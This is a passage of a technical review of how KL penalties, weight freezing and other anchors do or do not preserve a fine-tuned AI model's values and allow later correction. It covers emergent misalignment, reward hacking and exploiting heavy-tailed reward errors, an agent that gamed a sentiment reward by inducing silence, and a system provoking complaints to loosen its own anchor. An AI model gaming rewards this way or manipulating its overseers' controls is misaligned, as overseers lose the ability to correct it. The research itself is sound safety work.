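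In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, the best overall method was to mix in 5 per cent of ordinary, well-behaved examples instead of anchoring the model. They chose examples that were much less predictable to deliberately misaligned models than to the original model. On legal data, broad misalignment fell to 0.8 per cent while the model learned nearly all of the narrow behaviour. However, it gave incoherent answers to 15 per cent of the general questions, compared with about 2 per cent under the KL penalty.

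Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues reached a different ranking when they compared seven methods in *Selective Generalization*. Adding alignment data to the training mix was not enough to prevent misalignment, and a KL penalty measured on that data outperformed more sophisticated methods. The two results may be compatible, because randomly chosen examples did worse than selected ones in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, and Azarbal and colleagues applied their penalty to the situations they wanted to protect instead of to the new task. *Selective Generalization* still found a consistent tradeoff between new capabilities and alignment.

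### Which new tasks the penalty blocked

To test harmless learning, Kaczér and colleagues created an arithmetic task in which the usual symbols have different meanings. In one version, a plus sign means multiply and a multiplication sign means add. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered between 30 and 38 per cent of problems correctly on three such versions. With the KL penalty at β = 0.1, it stayed at its starting score of 0 to 1 per cent. When the symbols kept their normal meaning, the penalised model scored 48 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for ordinary fine-tuning.

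Learning was surely blocked partly because the reference policy gives the correct answers almost no probability, but this does not explain why the block was complete. In the one-choice calculation used earlier for the robot and the vase, training on examples of an answer that the reference gives once in 10,000 times raises its probability to about 89 per cent at β = 0.1. A real answer needs several unlikely tokens in a row, which makes learning harder. The model also saw the data only once, and even a model trained without the penalty had learned little more than a third of the task by then. The way the training software adds up the penalty over tokens could also matter. A penalty of β = 0.1 may therefore not have the same strength in practice as it has in a simple formula.

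The same penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that rarely appears in training data. The model scored 0 before training, 41.6 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6 per cent with the KL penalty. The three-point advantage comes from one run, so it is safest to conclude only that the penalty did not hinder learning. Kaczér and colleagues leave open how often it would do so on real tasks. The results may differ between the two tasks because the Faroese answers are phrases copied from the passage. Once a model has learned to answer in that form, the reference policy may already assign fairly high probability to the right words, whereas the redefined symbols require the model to contradict something it has learned well.

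The reinforcement-learning test used a smaller model with 3 billion parameters and rewarded it for solving GSM8K problems in a set format. These figures are averages over three runs, each scored on 100 held-out problems:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | 90.7% |
| β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
| β = 1 | 61.3% |

At β = 0.1, the penalty lowered the score by about three points, which is within the variation between runs. At β = 1, the model performed worse than before training. An ideal KL-penalised policy gets at least as much reward on its training problems as the reference does, because leaving the reference unchanged would otherwise be better. The drop therefore reflects imperfect training or a change that did not carry over to new problems. The test measured only learning, so it does not show whether β = 0.1 would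 also have prevented misalignment during reinforcement learning.

### What happens when the penalty stops

A KL penalty restrains a model only while it is part of the training objective. Kaczér and colleagues report that *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) showed this. The penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment generalised after very little further training without the penalty.

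The one-weight example predicts this. The penalty doesn't change how the new data push on the weight, so once the trainer removes the penalty, the weight moves the rest of the way to the value the data favour. A company that applies an anchor in its own training therefore has no guarantee about what happens when a customer trains the model further.

Soligo and colleagues also offer a reason for the spread. In Kaczér and colleagues' summary, general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one narrow area, and the general solution is more stable. If so, L2-SP could favour general misalignment over narrow, because it penalises all weight changes equally and the general solution requires a smaller change. EWC might avoid this if the weights behind good general behaviour had high Fisher information, but the saturation problem gives some reason to doubt that they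 would.

Changing the learning rate may not help either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They found no run that learned the advice equally well but behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, broad misalignment grew as the model fitted the narrow data more closely. Joshi and colleagues did preserve general abilities by retuning the learning rate, but those abilities did not conflict with the new data.

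Zhang and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment may partly be catastrophic forgetting of the safety training. Kaczér and colleagues' control runs, which trained the model on good answers in each area, allow a rough check. Training on good code raised broad misalignment from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent, while training on flawed code raised it to 4.0 per cent, so forgetting could account for about a third of that effect. In medicine, broad misalignment was 19.8 per cent after training on bad answers and zero after training on good ones. Forgetting alone cannot explain that difference, so the anchor there was counteracting something the model was learning.

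The results of these experiments may also depend on accidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a handful of good examples could almost immediately undo emergent misalignment and keep it from returning. Most of this effect was an artefact of answer length. When the researchers matched the lengths while preserving the meaning, they could again push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. This is one of the few results here about reversing a disposition, and it shows that differences in answer length can distort a measurement of correctability.

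### Freezing the weights behind refusals

If a soft anchor allows too much change, a designer might consider freezing weights completely. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama 2 chat models for weights that mattered for refusals but not for general abilities. These weights made up only about 3 per cent of the total. Freezing them protected refusals only against minor changes to the model. Wei and colleagues suggest that later training may create new pathways that bypass the frozen weights.

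Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, froze much larger shares. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training, froze the weights most relevant to it and then trained the model on another task. With nothing frozen, the model complied with 53.8 per cent of harmful requests, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of disguised ones. Freezing 10 per cent of the weights reduced this to 34.0 per cent, and freezing half reduced it to 18.4 per cent. Each further increase added less protection and left more weights that no later correction could change. A correction might still work through the unfrozen weights, as the harmful drift did, but a designer could not count on that.

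Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to the coordinates used to describe the weights. In an earlier example, the old loss depended only on the sum of two weights. Freezing the first weight does not protect the sum, because the second can still change. If the trainer instead describes the weights by their sum and difference, freezing the sum fully protects the old behaviour and leaves the difference free for new learning.

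The method applies this idea to every layer it protects. It runs the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, records the inputs to the layer and finds the directions in which those inputs vary most. It then expresses the layer's weights in coordinates along these directions and freezes the coordinates where changes most affect the loss on refusals. With 10 per cent of the new coordinates frozen, harmful compliance was 14.7 per cent, lower than with half the original weights frozen.

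A second experiment makes the advantage look smaller. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had already had extensive safety training, ordinary fine-tuning gave 20.8 per cent harmful compliance and 41.2 per cent on GSM8K. Freezing in the original coordinates gave 9.2 and 40.4 per cent, and freezing in the new ones gave 6.9 and 39.0 per cent. The new coordinates therefore preserved slightly more refusals but reduced the mathematics score slightly more. Reducing the frozen share from 10 per cent to 1 per cent made almost no difference. This could mean that a few coordinates hold most of the refusal behaviour, or that training in the new coordinates helps for some other reason. Training in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would help distinguish between these explanations.

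Freezing the wrong weights may be worse than freezing none. Kim and colleagues also tested SN-Tune, an older method that freezes neurons it identifies as important for safety. On all six models in their main comparisons, SN-Tune led to more harmful compliance than ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 54.4 per cent with SN-Tune and 9.3 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning. But the researchers chose a separate learning rate for each method, so freezing may not account for the whole difference.

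### Anchoring some tokens more than others

A KL penalty can also vary within a single answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) observes that safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a model's answers, and that the difference from the model before safety training fades after that. It therefore proposes a training loss that protects the model's probabilities at those early positions, on the reasoning that a model that still begins with a refusal will usually continue with one.

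This anchor can be strong on the tokens that decide the disposition and weak elsewhere, so it should interfere less with new tasks than a uniform penalty of the same strength. Its effect on correction depends on where in the answer the fault lies. When a resident asks the household robot about another resident, the robot's opening words largely settle whether it gossips or declines. If it has a habit of gossiping, a strong penalty on those words would protect that habit. If later tokens carried a much weaker penalty, training might more easily teach the robot to begin the story and break off halfway than to decline at the outset.

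*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects tokens by identity rather than position. It compares a safety-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B with the base version on harmful questions, and picks the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most. Later training then constrains the model's confidence in those tokens. This comparison finds whatever the safety training changed, including its mistakes. If a model had learned to apologise and refuse too often, the words it uses for this would probably be among the 50.

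### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that a trainer has to restrain both weights and activations. A layer multiplies its input activations h by its weights W. For small changes, its output therefore changes by roughly

W × (change in h) + (change in W) × h

Constraining only the weight or only the activation still allows the output to change, because the output is their product. A weight W = 2 and an activation h = 3 give an output of 6. Raising the activation to 4 with the weight fixed changes the output to 8, and raising the weight to 2.5 with the activation fixed changes it to 7.5.

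The argument that constraining weights alone is insufficient holds only if the constraint leaves some weights free, as practical methods do. A layer's input activations depend on the prompt and on the weights in earlier layers, so if a trainer held every weight in the network fixed, no activation could change on a given prompt. Activation constraints have a more fundamental limitation, because the trainer can check activations only on the prompts in a reference set.

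Peng and colleagues combine a hard constraint on weights with a soft anchor on activations. The hard constraint removes the part of each weight update that would change a layer's output on a set of harmful requests. The soft anchor penalises changes in the refusal-linked features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

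Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers, averaged over three ordinary tasks, fell from 52.5 to 10.8 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on the tasks. On Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 64.5 to 24.2 per cent. When half of the data for the film-review task was harmful, the rate was 30.8 per cent with the method and 82.0 per cent with ordinary training. The method was less stable at higher learning rates, with harmful answers rising from 35 to 68 per cent by the time the learning rate reached 0.0001.

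Each half of the method alone beat most existing defences, and the combination did best on all four models tested. This is a good reason to use both, though the results for each half slightly weaken the claim that either alone is insufficient. Both halves need a set of harmful requests that the original model correctly refused. Protecting honesty this way would require a comparable set of situations in which the model had been honest.

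### How far a new task can stand in for a correction

Nearly all of these experiments measure explicit refusals in models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. A refusal is short, easy to recognise and often visible in the first few words. Honesty when a lie would go unnoticed has none of these features, and a method that preserves the wording of refusals might not help preserve it. Kaczér and colleagues come closest to measuring a broader disposition, using 24 questions and models of at most 32 billion parameters.

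Comparisons between papers are also unreliable. Kim and colleagues report 41.2 per cent accuracy for Llama-2-7B-Chat after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, while Peng and colleagues report 70.8 per cent. With baselines this far apart, a reader cannot tell whether one paper's method is better than another's.

The bigger problem is that learning a new task doesn't show whether the model's early dispositions can still be corrected. Those dispositions mostly have no bearing on a task such as mathematics, so an anchor can allow the model to learn the task and still block any change to them. This is clearest with dark experience replay, which barely affects mathematics because its penalty applies only to stored examples. Suppose the household robot's buffer includes conversations in which it gossiped 99 per cent of the time, and its makers now train it on examples of declining to gossip. At the penalty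 strength used in the earlier example, the robot would still gossip 97 per cent of the time, and the problem would not show up in its mathematics score.

The tests with harmful data come closer to measuring correctability, because the data directly contradicts what the model learned earlier. A method that preserves the model's refusals when 30 per cent of the examples contradict them would presumably preserve them just as strongly if the refusals were mistaken and the new examples were right.

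Excessive refusal would make a good test case because it is a real fault that models acquire together with a disposition their designers want, and public test sets for it already exist. Researchers could start with a model that refuses too much, train it on an ordinary task with and without an anchor, and then give both versions the same examples of harmless requests answered helpfully. They could count how many examples each version needs before it reliably answers such requests while still refusing harmful ones. That count would measure correctability much more directly than a GSM8K score.

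## Why staying close to a reference policy can fail to preserve its values

The argument for using a KL penalty to preserve values is that the reference policy behaves acceptably and the penalty keeps the new policy close to it in KL divergence, so the new policy will behave acceptably too.

Staying close to a reference policy guarantees acceptable behaviour only under two assumptions, and both can fail. The first is that a small KL divergence rules out the behaviour the designers fear. The second is that the reference is acceptable in every situation the new policy will meet, including those nobody has checked.

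### What a rare action costs

Suppose the household robot's reference policy would lock a resident out of the house once in a million opportunities. A new policy that does so every time has a KL divergence of only ln(1,000,000) = 13.8 nats from the reference. For an action a thousand times rarer, the divergence rises by 6.9 nats, because it grows with the logarithm of the rarity.

The divergence is smaller if the new policy does this only some of the time:

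| New policy locks the resident out | KL from the reference |
|---|---|
| 100% | 13.8 nats |
| 50% | 6.2 nats |
| 10% | 1.06 nats |
| 1% | 0.08 nats |
| 0.1% | 0.006 nats |

Ziegler and colleagues set KL targets of 6 and 10 nats. A policy could lock the resident out 48 per cent of the time at the first target and 76 per cent at the second.

Whether training produces this change depends on the reward. The KL penalty for a divergence of 13.8 nats is 1.38 units of reward at β = 0.1, and 0.28 at β = 0.02, one of the better values for InstructGPT. If a mistake in the reward favours locking the resident out by more than this penalty, the best policy does it more often than not.

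A KL penalty can preserve the reference policy's firm preferences, but it cannot supply preferences that the reference lacks. If the reference gives a good answer and a bad one the same probability, the penalty does not favor the good one. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, derives from the closed-form optimum that which answer becomes more likely then depends only on the proxy reward. For example, if a frank answer and a flattering one start out equally likely, and the proxy reward mistakenly scores the flattering one 0.2 higher, the flattering one becomes 7.4 times as likely at β = 0.1.

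### How true reward changes with distance

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of answers. They used these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models to score well on a small reward model and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

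The small model's score kept rising, but true reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that true reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

d × (a − b ln d)

where a and b are fitted constants. By this formula, true reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back at its starting level at d = exp(a/b), where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, which moves the peak further out. No single distance is therefore safe for every reward model.

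Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one at various strengths, true reward still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping training early would have. It also raised the proxy reward at a given distance without measurably raising the true reward, which widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

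A penalty that works like early stopping can still be useful in a long second stage, because it keeps holding the policy back without anyone having to choose when to stop. But in these experiments it did not favour better policies over worse ones at the same distance from the reference policy.

The same curve appears in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it fitted the results with about half the typical error of a quadratic. The right distance probably also depends on how much preference data the trainer has. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) criticises earlier research for often taking the proxy reward as given, and treats the amount of data and the permitted divergence as separate budgets.

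### Rare but enormous reward errors

A reward model may be roughly right about most answers and wildly wrong about a few. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a large value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

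The proof shows how to build such a policy:

1. Choose a high threshold t.
2. Scale up the probabilities of all answers with a reward above t by the same factor, until they add up to c/t.
3. Scale down all other answers slightly to make room.

Each boosted answer has a reward above t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most roughly (c/t) × ln(1/P), where P is the probability that an answer from the reference policy has a reward above t. If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

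The table uses c = 10. The reward under the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case. In every row, the average reward rises by at least 10.

| Threshold t | How often the new policy exceeds t | KL with a heavy tail | KL with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
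| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy-tailed reward, the policy gets its extra reward by changing about one answer in 10,000. With the light-tailed reward, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, whatever the threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed reward, limiting the KL divergence also limits the gain in reward.

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy nearly always behaves like the reference, so true utility hardly changes if it is light-tailed. For someone who wants to preserve early values, this is less alarming than the word "catastrophic" suggests. But by the same construction, if the harm done by the reference's possible actions is heavy-tailed, some policies very close to the reference have arbitrarily high expected harm.

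The theorem proves only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed β is more likely to let both reward and divergence grow. They are more worried about a controller that holds the divergence at a target, as in some of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments. At a fixed divergence, a policy can still increase its proxy reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and offset the divergence this adds by letting the quality of its other answers decline.

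Light-tailed error is not enough to make a KL penalty safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, then lowering β raises utility without limit. But real errors probably depend on quality. In one of their counterexamples, quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its errors on answers within one standard deviation of the average have a standard deviation of 2. An answer with a reward of 6 is then almost certainly a mediocre answer with a large error, because answers with a true quality of 6 are far rarer. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

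They also measured the tails of two openly available reward models. One, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model, which suggests a light tail. Its scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify. The researchers then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence 1 per cent of the time would have been 13.35 nats from the Llama model, and its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. These tests make the heavy-tailed theorem less of a concern for the two models, although the researchers could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

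### A reference that imitates trusted people

The reference policy is often a network trained to imitate people, and designers may trust it only because they trust those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, point out that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. The new policy and the people's own policy can therefore both be close to the network and still be infinitely far from each other.

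Suppose a trusted housekeeper never opens residents' letters. A robot trained to imitate her cannot completely rule this out, and opens them 1 per cent of the time. Imitation training minimises the KL divergence from the housekeeper to the robot, which is 0.01 nats here. Reinforcement learning then raises the rate to 50 per cent. The KL divergence from the retrained robot to the original robot is 1.61 nats, but the divergence from the retrained robot to the housekeeper is infinite, because she never opens the letters.

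Better imitation does not necessarily solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal learner that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. For each explanation, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event, such as the household's first power cut, and then predicts reward-seeking actions. Until the event happens, both fit the data equally well, so the learner cannot reject the second explanation and can only give it less weight for being a longer program.

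If the extra instructions take k bits, the weight is smaller by a factor of about 2^k. An agent that adopts the reward-seeking behaviour after the event therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about k × ln 2 nats. For example, with 20 extra bits, the factor is about a million and the limit is about 13.9 nats. This limit applies to the total divergence, however long the agent pursues the reward. The instructions have to specify the event, the reward and a way of searching for a good plan. Maximising a sum of rewards takes very little code, so a short description can produce behaviour that no demonstrator would have chosen.

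As demonstrations accumulate, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A designer therefore cannot count on extra data to make a large KL budget safe.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Its reference policy was also Mixtral, without further training.

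Cohen and colleagues tried a constant penalty on each token, but had trouble finding a useful strength. A weak penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, and a strong one kept the agent from learning. So they built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget over each 256-token conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the software that scored the replies gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so staying silent used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used almost its whole budget on staying silent but could not do so completely.

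Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat agent 88.7 per cent of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 84.7 per cent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often, even though the average divergence per token was lower. A trainer who monitors only that average could therefore miss a lasting change caused by a few early tokens.

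The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator into a simple pattern with little KL penalty. It does not test the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward, and Mixtral is not the ideal learner in the theorem. Mixtral may continue the silence only because language models tend to repeat patterns. In that case, the result would be relevant to current systems even if the theorem is not.

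### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring to a pessimistic imitator. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

Suppose a stranger comes to the door during a fire alarm, and three models disagree about what the housekeeper would do:

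| | Open the door | Keep it shut | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | |
| Model C | 10% | 90% | |
| Pessimistic imitator | 10% | 10% | 80% |

If one of the models in the set is correct, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the housekeeper does. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of her. If she would never open the letters, neither would any policy at a finite distance from the imitator. Staying close to the reference then means staying close to the person the designers trust, although it would preserve her faults as well.

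The imitator needs someone available to help. If the models disagree enough, it never acts by itself. An earlier result shows that the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, but this only weakly limits how often it asks. For example, the probability of asking could equal t^(−0.4) at step t. It would fall to 0.4 per cent after a million steps, but the expected number of requests would still grow without limit.

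Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. An ensemble of networks could stand in for the set of models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might leave out the correct model. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits how far a system can surpass people.

### Replacing KL divergence with another distance

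Total variation distance measures how much probability a policy has moved, regardless of where, and gives less protection than KL divergence. A limit of 0.01 lets the robot lock a resident out 1 per cent of the time, even if the reference never would. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximise the proxy reward become more likely, even when the reference is the trusted person.

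Chi-squared divergence is stricter about rare actions. It averages the square of the probability ratio π/ρ over the reference's answers and subtracts 1. If the new policy takes one of two actions with probability q and the reference takes it with probability p, the chi-squared divergence equals

(q − p)² / (p × (1 − p))

If the reference policy takes an action one time in a million, a new policy that takes it 1 per cent of the time has a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the reference but a chi-squared divergence of 100. With a divergence limit of 1, the new policy could take the action up to 9.5 per cent of the time under KL divergence and up to 0.1 per cent under chi-squared.

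Chi-squared divergence also limits changes in average reward or harm. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of any quantity changes by at most the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the quantity's variance under the reference. The heavy-tailed reward in the earlier table has a variance of 0.75, so adding 10 to its average requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 133. If the tail is so heavy that the variance is infinite, this bound no longer limits the change.

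A stricter distance could also block corrections, so a fair comparison sets both penalties to allow the same correction. In the earlier gossiping example, a KL penalty at β = 0.1 let a reward gap of 1 almost eliminate the habit. A chi-squared penalty with a coefficient of about 0.005 allows the same correction. A faulty reward gap of the same size would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to 2.2 per cent under the KL penalty, but only to 0.01 per cent under chi-squared. Chi-squared is better at letting uncommon actions become more likely while limiting extremely rare ones, so it would be a poor choice if the correction itself required an extremely rare action.

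*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and Xie, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent a model from exploiting errors in its preference data, and proves better guarantees for a chi-squared penalty. Its method changes one line of Direct Preference Optimization, a popular way to train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the chi-squared penalty to how often an agent reaches each situation, because a small change in one action can lead to very different situations. It proves that this can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In its experiments, chi-squared was less sensitive to the coefficient than KL divergence and often led to higher true reward.

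More recently, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) responded to Kwa and colleagues in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They use Rényi divergence, a family of measures with an adjustable order, where order 1 is KL divergence and order 2 is the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that limiting Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the gain in proxy reward.

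Researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards made artificially heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi divergence penalties of orders 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. But the researchers set the penalty coefficient β to 1 throughout. Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, and KL divergence is the order 1 case, so the higher-order penalties were also stronger anchors. Raising a reward of 2 to the eighth power gives 256, which makes a KL penalty at β = 1 very weak by comparison. Comparing the penalties at their best β values would be more convincing.

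In a second experiment, the heavy tail came from the reward model's own weaknesses. The policy sent token numbers directly to the reward model, without the prompt, and could earn high scores with nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the reward kept rising while a separate reward model's score eventually fell. With orders 2 and 4, the two scores rose together. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on ordinary text and still have extreme errors for a policy to find. Zhang and colleagues note that common reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

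### How much protection remains

The KL penalty can still be useful despite these results. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that with an ordinary reward model, policies trained with the penalty performed much better than those trained without it. Retraining the reward model to give cautious scores to unfamiliar answers made the penalty unnecessary.

Too much caution can also reduce performance. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a standard method that optimises for the worst case among plausible rewards reached a peak true reward about a third lower than ordinary PPO's. They also object that anchoring to a reference suppresses valuable improvements and does not address what the system should be optimising.

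The threat from heavy tails disappears if the reward has upper and lower limits. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a method that replaces the raw score with a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that people would prefer the answer to a reference answer. But limits can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward were capped.

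Limiting the reward does little to preserve the reference policy's values if β is too low. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can multiply the odds of one action over another by at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.05, this is enough to raise an action's probability from one in a million under the reference to 99.8 per cent. At β = 0.145, the same action's probability cannot exceed about 0.1 per cent, while the largest possible correction still makes the gossiping robot decline 91 per cent of the time. But at this β, a sufficiently wrong reward could raise an action's probability from one in a thousand to about 50 per cent.

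## Correcting an anchored system by loosening, moving or resetting the anchor

An anchor's penalty depends on how far a system has moved, not on whether the move was an improvement. The KL formula contains only the new policy and the reference, and the EWC formula contains only the old weights, their Fisher information and the new weights. Suppose the household robot's reference policy gossips 99 per cent of the time and tells the truth 99 per cent of the time. Training it to decline to gossip 60 per cent of the time moves the policy 2.09 nats, and so does training it to lie 60 per cent of the time. At β = 0.2, either change has to raise the average reward by at least 0.42 to offset the penalty.

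A correction may even incur a larger penalty than a change driven by a faulty reward. Designers usually want to correct something the system does consistently, which requires moving it far from the reference, whereas a faulty reward may only have to shift behaviour that already varied in the reference. Getting the robot to decline 90 per cent of the time incurs a penalty of 3.82 nats. If the reference gives frank and flattering answers equally often, getting the robot to flatter 90 per cent of the time incurs only 0.37 nats.

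### Telling a correction from a corrupting influence

A trainer needs information from outside the penalty to treat corrections and errors differently. The strength of the feedback is one possible source, since a well-chosen β can let strong corrections through and hold back weaker errors. But strength shows only how firmly someone wants a change, so a confident mistake gets through as easily as a confident correction.

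Consistency is more promising, because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose the makers train the robot in 100 short stages with a very strong anchor, β = 10, and adopt the current policy as the new reference after each stage. A steady gap of 1 in favour of declining to gossip shifts the log-odds by 0.1 per stage, or 10 in total, which raises the rate of declining from 1 per cent to 99.6. If the gap is the same size but its sign is random in each stage, the typical total shift is only 1, which would raise the rate to 2.7 per cent if it favoured declining. A trainer with a fixed reference could get the same effect by averaging the feedback first. Neither method corrects a consistent error, such as raters' steady preference for flattery.

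People can also supply the missing judgment by controlling the anchor strength themselves. They keep β high by default and lower it once they have found a fault and agreed on the correction. The weakness is that a single β covers everything the robot does. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 lets a corrective reward gap of 1 almost eliminate the gossiping. But if the reward also mistakenly favours lying by 0.3, the same change raises the rate of lying from 1.8 to 17 per cent.

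The makers could avoid this by loosening the anchor only where the fault occurs. With β = 0.1 on questions about other residents and 0.5 on everything else, the robot declines to gossip 99.6 per cent of the time and still lies only 1.8 per cent of the time, provided that training on one kind of question does not affect the other. That is hard to ensure when both kinds of answer depend on the same weights. Loosening the anchor only on selected weights runs into this problem more directly, because the makers would have to find weights that affect the gossiping but not the honesty. Both methods also require the makers to know why the robot gossips. If it gossips because it is too eager to please whoever is asking, loosening the anchor only on questions about residents may teach it to make an exception for those questions without making it less eager to please.

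Human control of the anchor is useful only if the system cannot influence that control. If the robot's makers lower β whenever residents complain that the robot is unhelpful, a robot that provokes such complaints gets a looser anchor.

### Lowering the anchor strength, by hand or on a timetable

Loosening, moving and resetting the anchor can each let a correction through, but they differ in who or what decides when the anchor changes and in whether they still limit total drift.

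| Method | Who or what decides when | Limit on drift from the first-stage policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower β or λ | A person, after finding a fault | Wider, but still there |
| Schedule for β or λ | A timetable set in advance | Widens as the anchor weakens |
| Reference that follows slowly | A rate set in advance | None, unless the original keeps a share |
| Reference reset | A step count or a stalled reward | None |
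| Correct, then re-anchor | A person, after checking the result | Whatever that person enforces |

Lowering λ to prepare for a correction lets any second-stage data still in the training mix pull the weights further from the anchor. In the one-weight example, an anchor of stiffness 9 holds the weight at 0.1 against a second-stage pull of stiffness 1. If the anchor's stiffness is reduced to 1, the weight moves to 0.5 before the correction has begun. Similarly, misalignment that a KL penalty had suppressed returned when training continued without the penalty. It is therefore safer to remove the second-stage data from the mix before loosening the anchor.

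A schedule sets the anchor's strength in advance, so nobody has to decide when to change it. If β or λ falls over time, late corrections become easier, which suits faults that take years to notice. However, the anchor is then weakest when the policy has had the longest to learn to exploit errors in the reward. The decay factor in online EWC is a falling schedule, since it weakens the oldest penalties most. A rising schedule is more like a sensitive period in biology. If the stiffness starts at 1 and doubles with each stage, a correction of stiffness 1 moves the weight halfway in the first stage and only 6 per cent of the way in the fifth. Neither schedule depends on whether anyone has found a fault, so a rising one relies on the makers finding the important faults early.

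### Letting the reference follow the policy slowly

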